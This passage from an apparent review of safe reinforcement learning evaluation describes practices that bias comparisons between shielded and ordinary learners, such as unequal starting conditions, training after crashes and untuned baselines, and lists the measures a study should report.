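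The arm's 0% and the hospital robot's 3.5% therefore don't show which system is safer. The last definition is also the most lenient about timing, since it doesn't count a danger that passes before the end. Comparisons within one study avoid these differences if the study treats every method alike.

### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues say that many studies do not treat every method alike. When they tried to reproduce published results from the original code, they found three practices that favoured the safe method. Almost all of the reported improvements disappeared after they corrected for these practices. They state this in their introduction without giving figures for individual studies.

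**Easier starting conditions.** Some studies restricted where the safe learner could start but started the ordinary learner from a wider range of conditions. Suppose a shielded car always starts 30 m from the lorry at 10 m/s, while the unshielded car starts anywhere from 5 to 30 m away. A fifth of the unshielded car's starts are closer than the 10 m it needs to brake, so it may crash in those episodes however well it drives.

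**Training after an accident.** Some simulations continued after an accident that no real machine would survive. The ordinary learner then had to learn what to do after an accident as well as how to avoid one, whereas the safe learner never got into that situation. To avoid this problem, Hamilton and colleagues ended an episode as soon as their pendulum fell too far, so the learner didn't also have to learn to swing it back up.

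Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the pendulum's reward at every step, which made most rewards positive, so that an agent would not score better by failing quickly and ending the episode early.

Learning algorithms have settings, such as the learning rate, that strongly affect the results. Some researchers tuned these settings for their own method but left the ordinary learner at its default values.

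Reporting a single training run makes all this worse, because researchers can pick a lucky one. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends at least five runs with different random seeds. In their own study, they also tested each learner 100 times after training.

### What a study should report

At a minimum, readers need:

- the share of episodes that finished safely, finished with a violation, stopped safely or failed with a violation;
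- the definition of an unsafe state, and the number of violations and unsafe steps both during and after training;
- the intervention rate, per step and per episode, with a statement of who or what steps in;
- the time to the goal and the computing time per step;
- the average and spread over at least five training runs, with the same starting states, stopping rules and tuning effort for every method;
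- the same measures for the same trained learner with the override removed.

The fruit-cutting task shows why the first item needs separate categories. GPT-4o completed it in 92 of 100 episodes, 80 safely and 12 with an unsafe ending. A 92% success rate would have hidden this difference.

The last item is the test for dependence, which *NavRL* (2024) includes for a learned drone controller. The shield reduced collisions throughout, most clearly among moving obstacles, where the neural network was more likely to fail. This test belongs in a simulator when a failure could hurt someone or break the robot.

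Running the planner or backup policy alone is also worthwhile. Only the separate run of DWA in the hospital showed that this classical planner had about as few critical situations as the complete system.
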